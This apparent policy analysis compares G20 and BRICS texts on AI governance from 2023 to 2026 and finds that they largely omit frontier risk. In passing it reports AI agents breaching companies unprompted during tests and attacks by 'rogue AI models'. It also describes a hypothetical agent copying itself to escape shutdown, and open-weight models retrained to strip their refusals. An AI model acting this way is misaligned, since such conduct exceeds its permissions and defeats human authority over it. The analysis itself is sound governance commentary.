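The G20 ministers' *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) sets out 24 principles for emerging technologies in general and does not mention AI. The principles fall into three groups that follow a product's life, from research through validation and sale to adoption. Each group opens with "We aim to", and the ministers want members to apply the principles "in a flexible manner".

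The most important advice on regulation, in the third group, is that governments should apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate". For example, a medicines regulator would deal with AI that diagnoses disease, and a transport authority with self-driving cars. The ministers reason that these regulators already have the expertise and enforcement powers and understand the risks in their field. They advise limiting new regulation to "novel considerations" that existing law can't handle.

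This is sensible for most uses of AI, but a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any one sector. Bank supervisors can check how banks use it and health regulators can check how hospitals use it, but nobody is responsible for finding out before release whether the model can hack into bank and hospital systems.

Under the ministers' second condition, however, a government could cite the principles in support of a narrow law on frontier models, because loss of control is a very novel consideration. The fifth principle in the group also allows governments to update rules that "evolving technical capabilities" have made unsuitable. In context, the ministers probably mean removing outdated rules, but the wording would also permit stricter ones.

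The sixth principle asks governments to consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption". If a regulator takes two extra years to approve a tool that detects cancer earlier, some patients will die who would have lived. Officials can easily overlook this harm, because nobody can identify those patients and so nobody will blame the regulator. But the ministers do not ask governments to consider the harm from adopting something too early, except through general references to risk, and with frontier AI that harm could be much larger and harder to reverse.

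The ministers refer to testing several times, mostly as a way to help companies bring products to market. They support "regulatory sandboxes", supervised trials in which a company can try out a product with some rules suspended, and test facilities for assessing "feasibility or performance". None of this testing is meant to find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or would deceive the people monitoring it. The statement's fifth pillar includes a line on advancing "measurement science for AI", which could cover such work, but the ministers don't elaborate.

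The ministers also assume that supervised trials "carry lower risk" and so deserve quicker approval. That is normally true of drones or medical devices, but it was doubtful for frontier AI by September 2026, because Anthropic had disclosed in July that its model breached three companies during tests. The ministers do not mention that episode, the breach of Hugging Face or any other AI incident, and they do not propose that companies or governments report such incidents. Negotiators may have settled much of the wording before July, but the ministers adopted it weeks after both disclosures.

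### The missing advice on new regulatory bodies

The official text of the Carolina Principles does not advise against creating new AI regulators, although a Bloomberg report in Business Standard says the principles call on G20 countries to "avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI governance". Infocom, a Greek technology site, gives the same account as Bloomberg.

The United States does seem to have wanted G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that a White House official announced before the meeting that Washington would press members on this. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. It is unclear whether Canada or anyone else resisted the American request in the negotiations, but the ministers did not adopt it in writing.

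The ministers adopted a milder sentence, in which they call on members to write their own policies and keep control over how they govern emerging technologies, while leaving room for talks with other countries. A country could set up an AI safety regulator without contradicting this. An international body with powers over members would be harder to reconcile with it. On the fourth question, this makes Chapel Hill weaker than Maceió or Rio, where the G20 at least recognised a role for the United Nations.

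### From "safe, secure and trustworthy" to "secure and trustworthy"

The change in tone since 2024 is clearest in the adjectives the G20 uses for the AI it wants. In Maceió, Rio and Johannesburg, it wanted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. In Chapel Hill, the ministers kept "secure" and "trustworthy" but dropped "safe". That word does not appear in any of the three Chapel Hill texts, and "safety" appears once, in a passage about comparing product data between trading partners.

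| Wording on AI | Maceió (2024) | Chapel Hill (2026), all three texts |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI that ministers want | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | "secure and trustworthy" |
| The 2019 AI principles | Reaffirmed | Acknowledged |
| Human oversight | Yes | No |
| Bias | Yes | No |
| Disinformation | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes |
| Developing countries | Several passages, including one on digital divides | Named once, on intellectual property |

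The omission of "safe" should not be given too much weight, because the earlier texts did not define the word and a model that helps criminals attack a power grid is arguably not "secure and trustworthy". The ministers also say, in the first pillar, that their principles can maximise benefits "while protecting our peoples from risks". But they also omit human oversight, which was the closest the earlier texts came to addressing loss of control.

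The table also shows that the ministers cut back on fair access as well as risk. They write often about benefits for "all our peoples", meaning mostly the citizens of G20 countries, and much less about countries that have little AI. Of the four questions, the answers for Chapel Hill are no on the most capable systems, severe harm and a body. The ministers do make commitments, but to training, investment and adoption.

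### The American case and Jensen Huang's argument

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said the American hosts' message to guests was that "we want more growth and innovation around the world". According to IANS (2026), he argued that countries could apply the principles to any new technology and within any legal system. He also accepted that some technologies need new rules, and gave the example of drone delivery, because existing aviation law was not written for large numbers of small unmanned aircraft. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, emphasising confidence for entrepreneurs.

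The ministers write that governments should draw lessons from "how mature technologies evolved under prior policy frameworks". The view behind this is that early rules for a new technology are often wrong, because nobody yet knows how people will use it, and that bad rules can last for decades. It may be better to use existing laws, watch what happens and fill the gaps.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the argument more sharply in Chapel Hill. He advised governments to "regulate practical and actual harm, and not regulate theoretical and hypothetical harm", and said that companies should be responsible for developing the technology safely. Nvidia sells the chips on which most frontier models run, so he has an interest in light rules, but he could still be right. People can imagine an unlimited number of harms, and a regulator who tries to prevent all of them will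 stop many useful products.

The argument is strongest where harms are frequent, small and correctable, as with a faulty recommendation system, because regulators can wait for evidence. It's much weaker where the first serious case could kill a very large number of people, which is why governments regulate nuclear plants before an accident happens. By September 2026, Huang's distinction also no longer excluded all frontier risk, because AI agents had broken into real companies, which is actual harm by any ordinary standard. AI-assisted biological weapons and a full loss of control were still hypothetical.

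The US government was more cautious in its own conduct than in the text it promoted. In June it temporarily barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Business Standard reads this as a sign that Washington doesn't want models capable of powerful cyberattacks to reach its adversaries. Infocom, drawing partly on the Wall Street Journal, adds that the US government examines the most powerful systems before release, on a voluntary basis. Washington evidently took frontier risk seriously as a matter of national security but didn't ask the G20 to address it.

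### Reservations from Virkkunen, Altman and Hassabis

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, spoke most directly about the subject. In an interview after the meeting, she said the EU was eager to promote innovation but that AI was creating new threats. She cited the recent attacks by rogue AI models and said governments should "work together also to look at how we prepare for these kind of risks". The ministers had left such language out of their texts, but the EU still endorsed them, and Virkkunen said it was "not easy to agree among so many different countries".

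Sam Altman's position is less clear. He runs OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the July breach. Business Standard lists him, with Huang and Elon Musk, among the executives who supported the American call for faster adoption and a hands-off approach. Infocom reports that he and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also raised the need for international standards and oversight to deal with cybersecurity risks and other possible effects. The two accounts are compatible, since someone can want few rules for ordinary AI products and international supervision of the most dangerous systems. But Infocom quotes neither man, so its report is weak evidence of how much oversight they would accept.

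If it is right, the heads of two leading AI companies were asking for more international oversight than the ministers were willing to put in writing, so industry pressure alone can't explain why the texts omit frontier risk.

### Did every member agree?

Lutnick said that all the G20 nations had endorsed the principles, and his department published his description of "a historic moment of unity". Most news reports of unanimity trace back to him. The ministers worded their own texts more carefully. "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill" adopted all three texts there, which leaves open whether everyone attended. In Maceió, the ministers had called themselves "We, the G20 Ministers responsible for the Digital Economy".

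South Africa was almost certainly not at the Chapel Hill meeting. In April its finance minister, Enoch Godongwana, said the United States had not accredited his country for that month's G20 talks. Bizcommunity's *G20 rift widens as South Africa excluded from key finance discussions* (2026) concluded that this effectively shut South Africa out for the rest of the year. SABC News' *Lamola criticises G20 silence over SA’s exclusion from US meetings* (2026) reported that on 23 September, three weeks after Chapel Hill, Foreign Minister Ronald Lamola complained that other members were not speaking up about South Africa's exclusion from G20 meetings in the United States. Neither report mentions Chapel Hill, but neither suggests that the United States made an exception for that meeting.

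The Guardian Nigeria's *S’Africa absent as U.S. hosts first G20 Sherpa meeting* lists the members that attended the first preparatory meeting of the American presidency. Including the host, 20 of the G20's 21 members were present, all except South Africa. "All 20" may therefore be an accurate count of the governments present but misleading as a claim about the whole group.

There is no sign that any of the other 20 dissented. The British government published the G20 statement on its website, and *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations*, from Japan's Jiji Press, described it as a joint ministerial statement. China and Russia supported it even though, that same week, an account affiliated with Chinese state television had accused the United States of using AI safety boundaries to assert control over the technology. A text with little about safety was probably easier for both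 sides to accept.

### Disagreement in Asheville and Atlanta

In the same week of 2026 as the Chapel Hill meeting, the finance ministers met in Asheville, also in North Carolina, and failed to agree on a full joint statement. Wording on huge trade surpluses was among the sticking points (Brown, *China's objections derail G20 finance statement*, 2026). AI does not seem to have been one of them. The ministers supported investment in AI and called for responsible innovation, financial stability and stronger measures against technology-enabled crime, according to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026).

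Stan reports that the chair of the Financial Stability Board also warned them that week that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. Concern about large-scale misuse had therefore reached G20 ministers through an existing body with a mandate to monitor such risks. Two days later, the innovation ministers adopted three texts that did not mention large-scale misuse.

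The foreign ministers' meeting in Atlanta on 30–31 October produced only a chair's statement. The Rio Times, which had not seen the full text, lists its topics as supply chains, energy security, industrial overcapacity and civil nuclear technology, but not AI. The ministers disagreed about the wars. In Bengaluru, ministers had dealt with the same problem by confining the war in Ukraine to a section that Russia rejected and agreeing on everything else.

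The Atlanta statement binds only the United States, while the ministers who attended the Chapel Hill meeting agreed to the texts issued there. So AI policy, at least as Washington presented it, was one of the easier subjects for the G20 in 2026.

### What leaders are due to adopt in Miami

The American hosts plan to ask the leaders to adopt the Carolina Principles at Trump National Doral, near Miami, on 14–15 December. Adoption would give the principles the same political standing as the 2019 AI principles. Governments could then choose between the 2019 text, which asks for AI to be "robust, secure and safe", and the Carolina Principles, which ask governments to consider the drawbacks of delay.

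The rest of the summit's AI agenda is less certain. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. G20 Presidency* lists new technologies as one of the American presidency's three themes and reports that development, inequality and sustainability are no longer on the agenda. In July, The Star's *US hollows out G20 agenda* (2026) cited sources who said Washington saw the summit as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping. Marco Rubio expects delegations from 34 countries, Cotidianul (2026) reports.

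South Africa will not be among them unless the United States reverses its decision. German chancellor Friedrich Merz has called on the United States to invite South Africa. But South Africa's ambassador in Washington, Roelf Meyer, said on 26 October that his country had moved on and was already talking to Britain, the next host, according to Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026).

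If the leaders can't agree on the wars, the United States could again publish a chair's statement. It could also ask the leaders to adopt the Carolina Principles separately, since ministers from the countries due to attend have already accepted the wording. Adding a sentence on frontier risk would mean reopening the Principles or addressing the subject in the leaders' declaration.

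## BRICS leaders' texts from 2023 to 2026

At their Rio de Janeiro summit in July 2025, the BRICS leaders adopted a separate document about AI, which the G20 leaders had not done. The Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence is much longer than the AI section of any of the three G20 declarations and, unlike them, mentions AGI. But most of it is about access, sovereignty and development, and the danger the leaders see in AGI is that a few actors will control it.

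### Johannesburg and Kazan

BRICS leaders had said little about AI before their Johannesburg summit in August 2023. There, China's president, Xi Jinping, announced that the members had agreed to start an AI study group within the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, which connects telecoms research centres in member countries. He told the other leaders that they should fend off risks together and develop widely accepted standards to make AI more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable.

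In that list, "controllable" could refer to keeping control of an advanced AI system, but Chinese officials also use the word for technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers, and Xi did not explain which he meant. He was speaking for China, so the other leaders did not endorse his wording by agreeing to the group. He described the group's work as exchanging information and cooperating on technology, which is very different from testing or supervising AI systems.

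In October 2024 the BRICS leaders met in Kazan, Russia, and wrote about a more "equitable, just, democratic and balanced multipolar world order" (BRICS, 2024). In keeping with that theme, their main point about AI was that developing countries need fair rules on data to benefit from the technology. They made this point in almost the same words in Rio nine months later.

### What the Rio statement covers

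The BRICS leaders adopted the AI statement on 6 July 2025, when Brazil chaired the group. CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, calls it the first consensus document on AI governance from the group's leaders. It has a four-paragraph introduction and five parts. Four of the parts cover multilateralism and digital sovereignty; market regulation, data and access to technology; equity and sustainable development; and ethical and responsible AI. The other is titled "The Road Ahead".

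CGTN counts only four "pillars", presumably because the last part, on plans for the future, has just two paragraphs. The leaders put their paragraph on AGI, the topic closest to frontier risk, in that part and not beside the paragraph on safety.

The leaders describe the contents as "guidelines", which governments should apply through national law, international frameworks and technical standards. Each government can decide how far to apply them, and the leaders set up no procedure for checking what governments have done.

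The leaders also write that the guidelines "strictly refer to the use of AI in the non-military domain". This excludes autonomous weapons and AI in the command of nuclear forces, but it also creates an awkward distinction between similar frontier risks. The guidelines are relevant if a criminal gang uses an AI model to shut down a power grid, but not if an army's cyber unit uses the same model for the same attack. Because the exclusion depends on the use, the guidelines only partly cover a general-purpose model that a company sells to both hospitals and armed forces.

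The leaders give no reason for excluding military AI. China, India and Russia all have large armed forces and would probably have been reluctant to negotiate over military AI in a document about development. Without the exclusion, the leaders might not have agreed on a document at all. The exclusion still means the guidelines do not apply to some of the people best equipped to cause severe harm with AI.

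The statement's most forceful wording is about institutions. The leaders write that countries must avoid "fragmentation and duplication of global AI governance efforts" and add "at all costs", a phrase they use for nothing else. They want the United Nations at the centre, and they warn that the spread of separate initiatives could widen existing inequalities between countries. This concern is reasonable for governments that are rarely invited to smaller meetings. But much of the detailed international work on frontier risk has taken place in such meetings, including the session on testing at Bletchley, which China, India and Brazil did not attend. A reader could take the passage as an argument against these meetings, although the leaders also recognise "complementary roles" for regional and other frameworks.

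### The 21 paragraphs by subject

After the introduction, the statement has 21 paragraphs, each with its own heading. They are divided into five parts of three, six, five, five and two paragraphs. The table lists each paragraph once, under its main subject.

| Main subject | Paragraphs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules | The UN's role; cooperation with companies and others; digital sovereignty; technical standards; a common BRICS position | 5 |
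| Access and development | Competition; data governance; access to technology; open AI; availability to all; sustainable development | 6 |
| Economic, social and environmental effects | Intellectual property; environment; work; education; cultural inclusion; bias | 6 |
| Human oversight, disinformation and misuse | Public interest; false content; safety | 3 |
| AGI | AGI | 1 |

Eleven of the 21 paragraphs are mainly about access, sovereignty and development, or twelve if the paragraph on AGI is classified by the danger it describes. Only one is mainly about safety, or three if those on human oversight and false content are included.

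Sorting by main subject hides some passing references, such as the one to "ensuring safety and security of their citizens from AI risks" at the end of the BRICS leaders' paragraph on digital sovereignty. The leaders treat this as each country's right to protect its own people, and they put it last in a list that starts with the benefits of the digital economy. National measures work for many AI risks, since a country can regulate how its own banks or police use AI. They work less well against a model that a company trains in one country and a criminal uses from a second to attack a third.

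"Risk" or "risks" appears ten times in the statement, but not in the paragraph on AGI. The leaders apply the word to working conditions, biased data, the misrepresentation of cultural heritage and malicious use.

### "Both immediate and long-term risks"

The four-sentence safety paragraph is headed "Safety and Trust must be Inherent to AI Systems". "Inherent" implies that developers should build safety in from the start rather than add it after something goes wrong. The paragraph's opening is milder. The BRICS leaders "acknowledge the need" for "safe, ethical, trustworthy, and responsible AI development", which probably any government would be willing to do.

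In the next sentence, the leaders write that countries must work together to encourage innovation and widen access, while "addressing both immediate and long-term risks". "Long-term risks" is the phrase in the statement that could most easily cover frontier risk. People who write about AI often use it for loss of control and other catastrophes, and a diplomat who wanted BRICS to discuss those could cite it. But it could also refer to job losses and rising electricity use, which the leaders discuss elsewhere in the statement.

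The sentence also presents promoting innovation and access as what countries "must" do, and dealing with risk as part of doing it. They are to do this "in accordance with national policies and security considerations", so each government chooses which long-term risks to take seriously.

The leaders then "reaffirm the importance of collectively addressing and protecting against" the risks of malicious use. This is closer to frontier risk, and "collectively" is stronger than leaving it to each country. Their examples of misuse are "fraud, computer attacks, cybercrimes, or data manipulation". A computer attack can be severe if it hits a hospital or a power grid, but listed with fraud and cybercrime it reads like ordinary crime. The list omits biological and chemical weapons. None of the four examples is obviously long-term, so the leaders give no example to illustrate the most important phrase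 in the paragraph.

They also apply the sentence to "AI systems, as well as other information and communications technologies". It therefore covers telephone networks and email in the same way as the most capable models. Governments have cooperated against cybercrime for decades, and this wording allows them to treat AI as another tool that criminals use.

A rule against malicious use does not cover systems that cause harm without a malicious user. This gap became obvious a year later, in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face though no criminal had told them to. The only part of the paragraph that covers such a case is the undefined term "long-term risks".

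The last sentence does contain a practical suggestion, that developers should design systems to enable "effective detection and prevention of misuse". An AI company could do this by screening requests, refusing to help with attacks and closing the accounts of people who keep trying. The leaders do not say who should check that companies do this, or how well a safeguard must work to be "effective", but the suggestion is more useful than anything about misuse in the G20 leaders' declarations.

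### "Ultimate authority and oversight from humans"

Two paragraphs earlier, under the heading "Public Interest Comes First", the BRICS leaders promise to foster "a harmonious human-machine relationship, with ultimate authority and oversight from humans". They want developers to keep building AI as "a powerful tool for augmenting human capabilities".

"Ultimate authority" is stronger than the G20's "human oversight". Someone can oversee a system by watching it and still be unable to stop it. Authority implies that people can overrule the system and that it will comply, and "ultimate" implies that this holds even when the system's own calculations favour a different action. If an AI agent copied itself to another computer when engineers tried to shut it down, the engineers would still have some oversight, because they could see what it was doing, but they would have lost authority over it.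 The leaders' phrase therefore describes what people would lose if they lost control of an AI system.

The leaders do not mention anything that could threaten human authority. The sentence is written as if that authority were already secure and governments only had to maintain it, which was a common view in 2025. They write that AI "continues to be built" as a tool, but companies were already selling agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The leaders could have used the question of whether such an agent is still a tool to set a limit on how much independence developers should give their systems, but they did not.

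The leaders use firmer verbs here than in the safety paragraph, writing that "we will foster" the relationship and "will prioritize human supervision", along with transparency and accountability. These are promises about their own conduct, but a government can prioritize supervision without guaranteeing it. "Human supervision" is also as broad as the G20's "human oversight", so a government could keep the promise without examining an advanced model.

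### AGI "in the hands of a few actors"

The paragraph on AGI has only two sentences. In the first, the BRICS leaders write that it is "crucial" to develop research on AGI ethically and deploy it responsibly, "with a view to helping accelerate economic growth", especially in emerging and developing countries. The heading, "A Prudent Approach is Needed Towards AGI", suggests that they would begin with what could go wrong instead.

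The leaders treat development as the purpose of AGI here. They do not suggest that anyone should slow down, test a system before using it, or hold back if they cannot control it. "Responsibly" could include all three, but the leaders define neither that word nor AGI.

The leaders warn in the second sentence that AGI "concentrated in the hands of a few actors" could worsen inequality and "create new forms of technological dependence". They do not say whether the actors are companies or countries. Both readings make sense because a few American and Chinese companies build most of the leading systems, and a country that relied on one of them for its hospitals, schools and tax office would be in a weak position in a dispute with the company or the company's home government.

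This is a serious concern, and some analysts count extreme concentration of power as a frontier risk in its own right. But it is different from loss of control, and the two can call for opposite policies. The obvious solution to concentration is to give AGI to more actors, but if nobody knows how to control it, each additional owner is another chance for something to go wrong. The phrase "in the hands of" also implies that somebody will control AGI, which would no longer be true after a loss of control.

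The second sentence begins with "if", so the leaders describe no danger from an AGI that everyone shares. Some of them may see such a danger, and "prudent" may be all that remains of a longer draft. Or they may regard AGI as so distant that only its ownership is worth negotiating over now. Either way, the paragraph is evidence that BRICS leaders take AGI seriously as a source of wealth and power, but only weak evidence that they see it as dangerous.

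The BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026), which brings together the members' national academies, shared the leaders' concern about concentration. It wrote that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms" and that this deepens the digital divide. The forum was writing about sustainable development and discussing present systems, not AGI.

### The four questions

The leaders distinguish very advanced AI from AI in general by mentioning AGI, which would be more capable than anything that existed in 2025. But they don't separately address the most capable models of the time. They mention generative AI in connection with jobs, and "foundational models", which developers adapt for many tasks, in connection with innovation.

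The BRICS leaders' texts barely address severe harm. The worst outcomes they describe are in the paragraph on false content, "Stick to the Facts", where the leaders say that realistic fake text, images and video could lead to "incitement of social unrest" and undermine trust in public institutions. People can die in unrest, but the leaders do not connect it to the most capable systems, and cheap software can produce a convincing fake. They respond with media education, ethical guidelines, regulation and tools for flagging falsehoods. These measures are more concrete than those they offer for misuse or AGI.

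The leaders commit to actions such as prioritising human supervision, but these commitments concern AI in general. Their commitment to address long-term risks is subject to each country's own policies.

The BRICS leaders' texts go further than any G20 declaration in naming bodies to deal with AI. The leaders want the UN at the core of AI governance, and they name two UN bodies they want to see working, the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither is specifically for frontier risk, and the leaders' stated concern is that developing countries should have "meaningful roles" in both.

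Very little of this reached the general declaration that the leaders adopted on the same day. Paragraph 16 of BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025) condenses the AI statement to four sentences. It keeps the references to a "milestone opportunity", the UN and capacity building for developing countries. Its only language on danger is "mitigate potential risks" and "addresses risks", and it does not mention misuse, human authority or AGI.

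### Open models, access and misuse

Brazil's public news agency headlined its report *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025). The leaders "encourage open-source development" and want more "resource-efficient, specialized, and open foundational models". They also want cooperation to "facilitate access to AI technology and critical components", which most likely means advanced chips, and to remove barriers to finance for AI research.

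An "open" AI model is usually one whose developer publishes the weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then download the model, run it and change it. A university in Nairobi, for example, can adapt it to Swahili without a foreign company's permission, and nobody can cut off the service or raise the price. This makes publishing the weights an especially useful policy for countries that worry about dependence.

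The same freedom extends to people who want to do harm. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of this for the copies that other people run. Users can retrain a copy to remove its refusals, often cheaply, and the company cannot recall the copies if it later discovers that the model helps people make a pathogen. Developers also cannot see what happens on other people's machines, which makes it difficult to meet at least the detection part of the leaders' own demand for "effective detection and prevention of misuse".

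The BRICS leaders write that openness allows "researchers, developers, and organizations to scrutinize, audit, and contribute to" safe and transparent systems. The argument is that many people looking for faults will find more of them than one company will, and that outsiders have no commercial reason to keep quiet about them. A health ministry, for example, could inspect a model itself instead of relying on the seller's claim that it works for the ministry's patients.

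This answer works well for faults that someone can correct after release, such as bias or poor results in a minority language. It's weaker for severe misuse, because an audit after publication would find a dangerous ability too late. The two aims would be compatible if independent experts tested the most capable models before developers published them, but the leaders do not propose this.

The size of the problem depends on which models the leaders have in mind. A small, specialised model that identifies crop diseases would not help someone plan a cyberattack, and the phrase "resource-efficient, specialized" suggests that many of the models they want are of this kind. They add "in line with national policies and priorities", so a government could support open models in general and still restrict the most dangerous ones.

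Wider access can reduce risk as well as increase it. Hospitals in poor countries face the same criminals as hospitals in rich ones, and they will need good AI tools to defend themselves. In the sentence on access, the leaders also mention "risk management frameworks", as something countries need to "effectively leverage AI technologies". They do not discuss whether some systems might be too dangerous to share.

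### Does the statement mirror China's initiative?

Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and the foreign ministry published the text. It has much in common with the Rio statement, so some readers treat the statement as Chinese policy under a BRICS label. Comparing the two texts supports that reading on access and sovereignty, but much less on risk.

| Subject | China's initiative (2023) | Rio statement (2025) |
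|---|---|---|
| Right to AI | Equal for all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system | For all countries, "irrespective of their stage of economic development" |
| Open source | Asks for AI technology to be available on open-source terms | Encourages it, in line with national policies |
| Barriers | Opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures | Asks countries to avoid barriers to AI development and supply chains |
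| United Nations | Supports talks on a new international institution for AI | Wants the UN at the core and backs its existing plans |
| Human control | Developers should ensure that AI always remains under it | "Ultimate authority and oversight from humans" |
| Testing | A system of tests and assessments based on levels of risk | Independent audits for bias |
| Misuse | By terrorists, extremists and organised crime | Fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation |
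| Military AI | Asks countries, especially major ones, to be prudent | Excluded |
| AGI | Not mentioned | Two sentences |

The two texts match closely in the top half of the table. According to both, every country has a right to develop AI, sharing is good and nobody should obstruct supply chains. The BRICS leaders are more diplomatic than China. China's complaint about coercive measures is plainly aimed at American restrictions on chip exports, while the Rio statement's passages on barriers could refer to almost any government.

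China's text is firmer on risk than the Rio statement. It tells developers to keep AI under human control at all times and proposes sorting systems by how dangerous they are, which is the basis of most serious plans for regulating frontier models. It also mentions terrorists, who are more likely than fraudsters to want mass casualties. The Rio statement contains none of this. It also omits the word "controllable", which Xi used in Johannesburg and China repeated in its initiative.

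China had already published stronger wording on frontier risk under its own name, so a Chinese objection to the ideas can't explain why the Rio statement is weak on the subject. China may not have pressed for that wording in BRICS, or other members may have resisted it, but we can't tell which from the statement.

The Rio statement also contains a great deal that China's initiative does not, and much of it seems to come from Brazil. It has full paragraphs on decent work and on payment for authors whose material companies use to train AI. Brazil had brought both workers' rights and copyright into the G20 declaration the year before. Some of the wording is also similar. The G20 leaders wrote of "growing digital divides within and between countries", and the BRICS leaders wrote of "growing digital and data divides, within and between countries".

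### What Brazil wanted

Brazil made AI governance one of the six priorities of its chairship. On the day the leaders adopted the statement, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the others that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries or a means of manipulation in the hands of billionaires. His remarks closely resemble the AGI paragraph's reference to "few actors", which suggests that the paragraph reflects what Brazil wanted and was not simply a compromise that removed a stronger warning.

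The host's website, BRICS Brasil, likewise emphasises that each country may write its own rules, build research capacity, gain technological autonomy, protect data and stimulate its digital economy. It then mentions infrastructure, local talent and, last, protecting citizens from AI's potential risks. China's CGTN gives a similar account, mentioning risk reduction alongside the needs of the Global South. Brazil and China evidently had different reasons for liking the statement, but neither presented it as a warning about advanced AI.

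### India's chairship and the May outcome document

In September 2025, the BRICS foreign ministers reaffirmed that they would implement the Rio decisions, including the AI statement (BRICS, 2025). India took over the chair in 2026 and hosted the next major foreign ministers' meeting in New Delhi on 14–15 May.

India issued BRICS's *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document* (2026) in place of a joint declaration. Defence24's *BRICS summit reveals fault lines over Middle East* (2026) attributes the lack of a joint declaration to disagreement over the Middle East, and there is no sign that AI was a point of dispute.

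The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026) reports the ministers' view that AI could create major opportunities for economic growth and sustainable development, and that countries should cooperate to make AI resources more accessible. The leaders made the same points in similar words in September, so negotiators had settled the outline of the leaders' passage on AI about two months before the breach of Hugging Face.

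### The New Delhi Declaration, September 2026

The leaders adopted the New Delhi Declaration on 12 September 2026. Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026) quotes their main sentence on AI in full. In it, the leaders "further note", a weak verb, that international cooperation on six aims would be "essential" for a fair and prosperous future, especially for the Global South. The aims are wider access to AI resources, energy efficiency, science and innovation, trustworthy technology, economic growth and social good, and finally "mitigating potential risks".

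The leaders qualify their aim of access to AI with the phrase "while ensuring its safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability". Safety appears early in the sentence, but again only as one item in a list, with no indication of what AI should be safe from.

The leaders had already used the phrase "potential risks" in Rio in July 2025. It was a fair description then, but by the time the breaches came to light in July 2026, some of the risks had become real. None of the passages on AI reported by Mint, by The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) or by Hindustan Times' *Brics leaders vow crackdown on ‘scam compounds’, push for coordinated global rules* refers to these breaches, to autonomous agents or to loss of control. Newspaper reports can't prove that a document with 140 points contains no such reference, but a response by BRICS leaders to the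 breaches would have been news, and all three newspapers are unlikely to have missed it. On this evidence, the leaders repeated the general phrase and did not address the breaches.

The timing is a partial excuse, because two months is short for a group that works by consensus and that spent the final days arguing about wars. But the leaders needed only a sentence, and they found room to congratulate India on its AI Impact Summit in February and to welcome the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

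In the declaration, the leaders use "frontier technologies" to mean new technologies in general. The Tribune reports that one passage on "emerging frontier technologies, including Artificial Intelligence" is about helping manufacturers, including small ones, to modernise their production. "Safe" also has an ordinary meaning in the passage on schools and universities. *Brics calls for safe, ethical AI use in education, backs academic mobility* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that the leaders support "safe, ethical, and human-centred" use of new technologies in education.

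The leaders were more precise about other harms. Of the risks in the Rio statement, they spelled out one about culture, repeating almost word for word that they "recognise risks relating to misappropriation and misrepresentation of knowledge, heritage, and cultural values" in AI models. They also said that rights holders should receive "fair remuneration" when companies use their work to train AI.

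They discuss online fraud in even more detail. According to Hindustan Times, the leaders expressed serious concern about "scam compounds", sites from which organised gangs cheat people with fake investments, romances and job offers. They want customs and tax authorities, police and financial intelligence units to cooperate more closely, and telecoms companies and technology platforms to share information so that investigators can find laundered money earlier. Fraud already affects large numbers of people in member countries, so this is a sensible priority. It also shows that BRICS leaders can agree on specific wording about a digital danger, including who should act on it, when enough of them want to.

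Some of the cybersecurity measures could help against frontier risk, although the leaders did not design them for it. Mint reports that the leaders support more contact between Computer Emergency Response Teams, the national teams that warn of attacks and help victims recover. The Tribune adds that they endorse annual cyber exercises in the financial sector and refer to a BRICS Rapid Information Security Channel. If AI agents attacked a bank in São Paulo, its defenders could use these contacts to alert colleagues in Mumbai, and their response would be much the same at first as if a person were responsible. The contacts would be less useful before an attack, because none of them involves testing AI models or asking developers to report dangerous behaviour.

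Sandeep K. Shukla, a cybersecurity expert who directs the technology institute IIIT Hyderabad, told Hindustan Times that the cooperation is not binding and that the declaration "does not go far enough to chart any roadmap". He also pointed out that the leaders encourage countries to sign the UN convention on cybercrime, which India, the host, had not signed.

The one firm promise on AI is "to implement the BRICS Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence", which Hindustan Times calls the central commitment. That statement is a set of guidelines with no deadlines, and the promise to implement it adds no new answer to any of the four questions. If governments took it literally, they would have to give people "ultimate authority" over AI systems and make developers build in ways to detect misuse, and both would be worthwhile. In Rio the leaders had said that they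 would "remain open to revisiting" the guidelines. The breaches of July 2026 were a good reason to do so, but none of the three newspapers reports any plan to revise them.

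## What the same governments have signed elsewhere

In the New Delhi Declaration of 12 September 2026, the BRICS leaders said little more about danger from AI than that countries should cooperate on "mitigating potential risks". Nine days later, the president of South Africa and the foreign minister of the UAE signed a call for human control of the most capable AI systems. The leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany and the European Commission also signed it, as did Turkey's foreign minister, 19 days after the G20 ministers adopted the Carolina Principles. Indifference alone therefore can't explain why these governments' G20 and BRICS texts leave out frontier risk.

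### What the September call asks for

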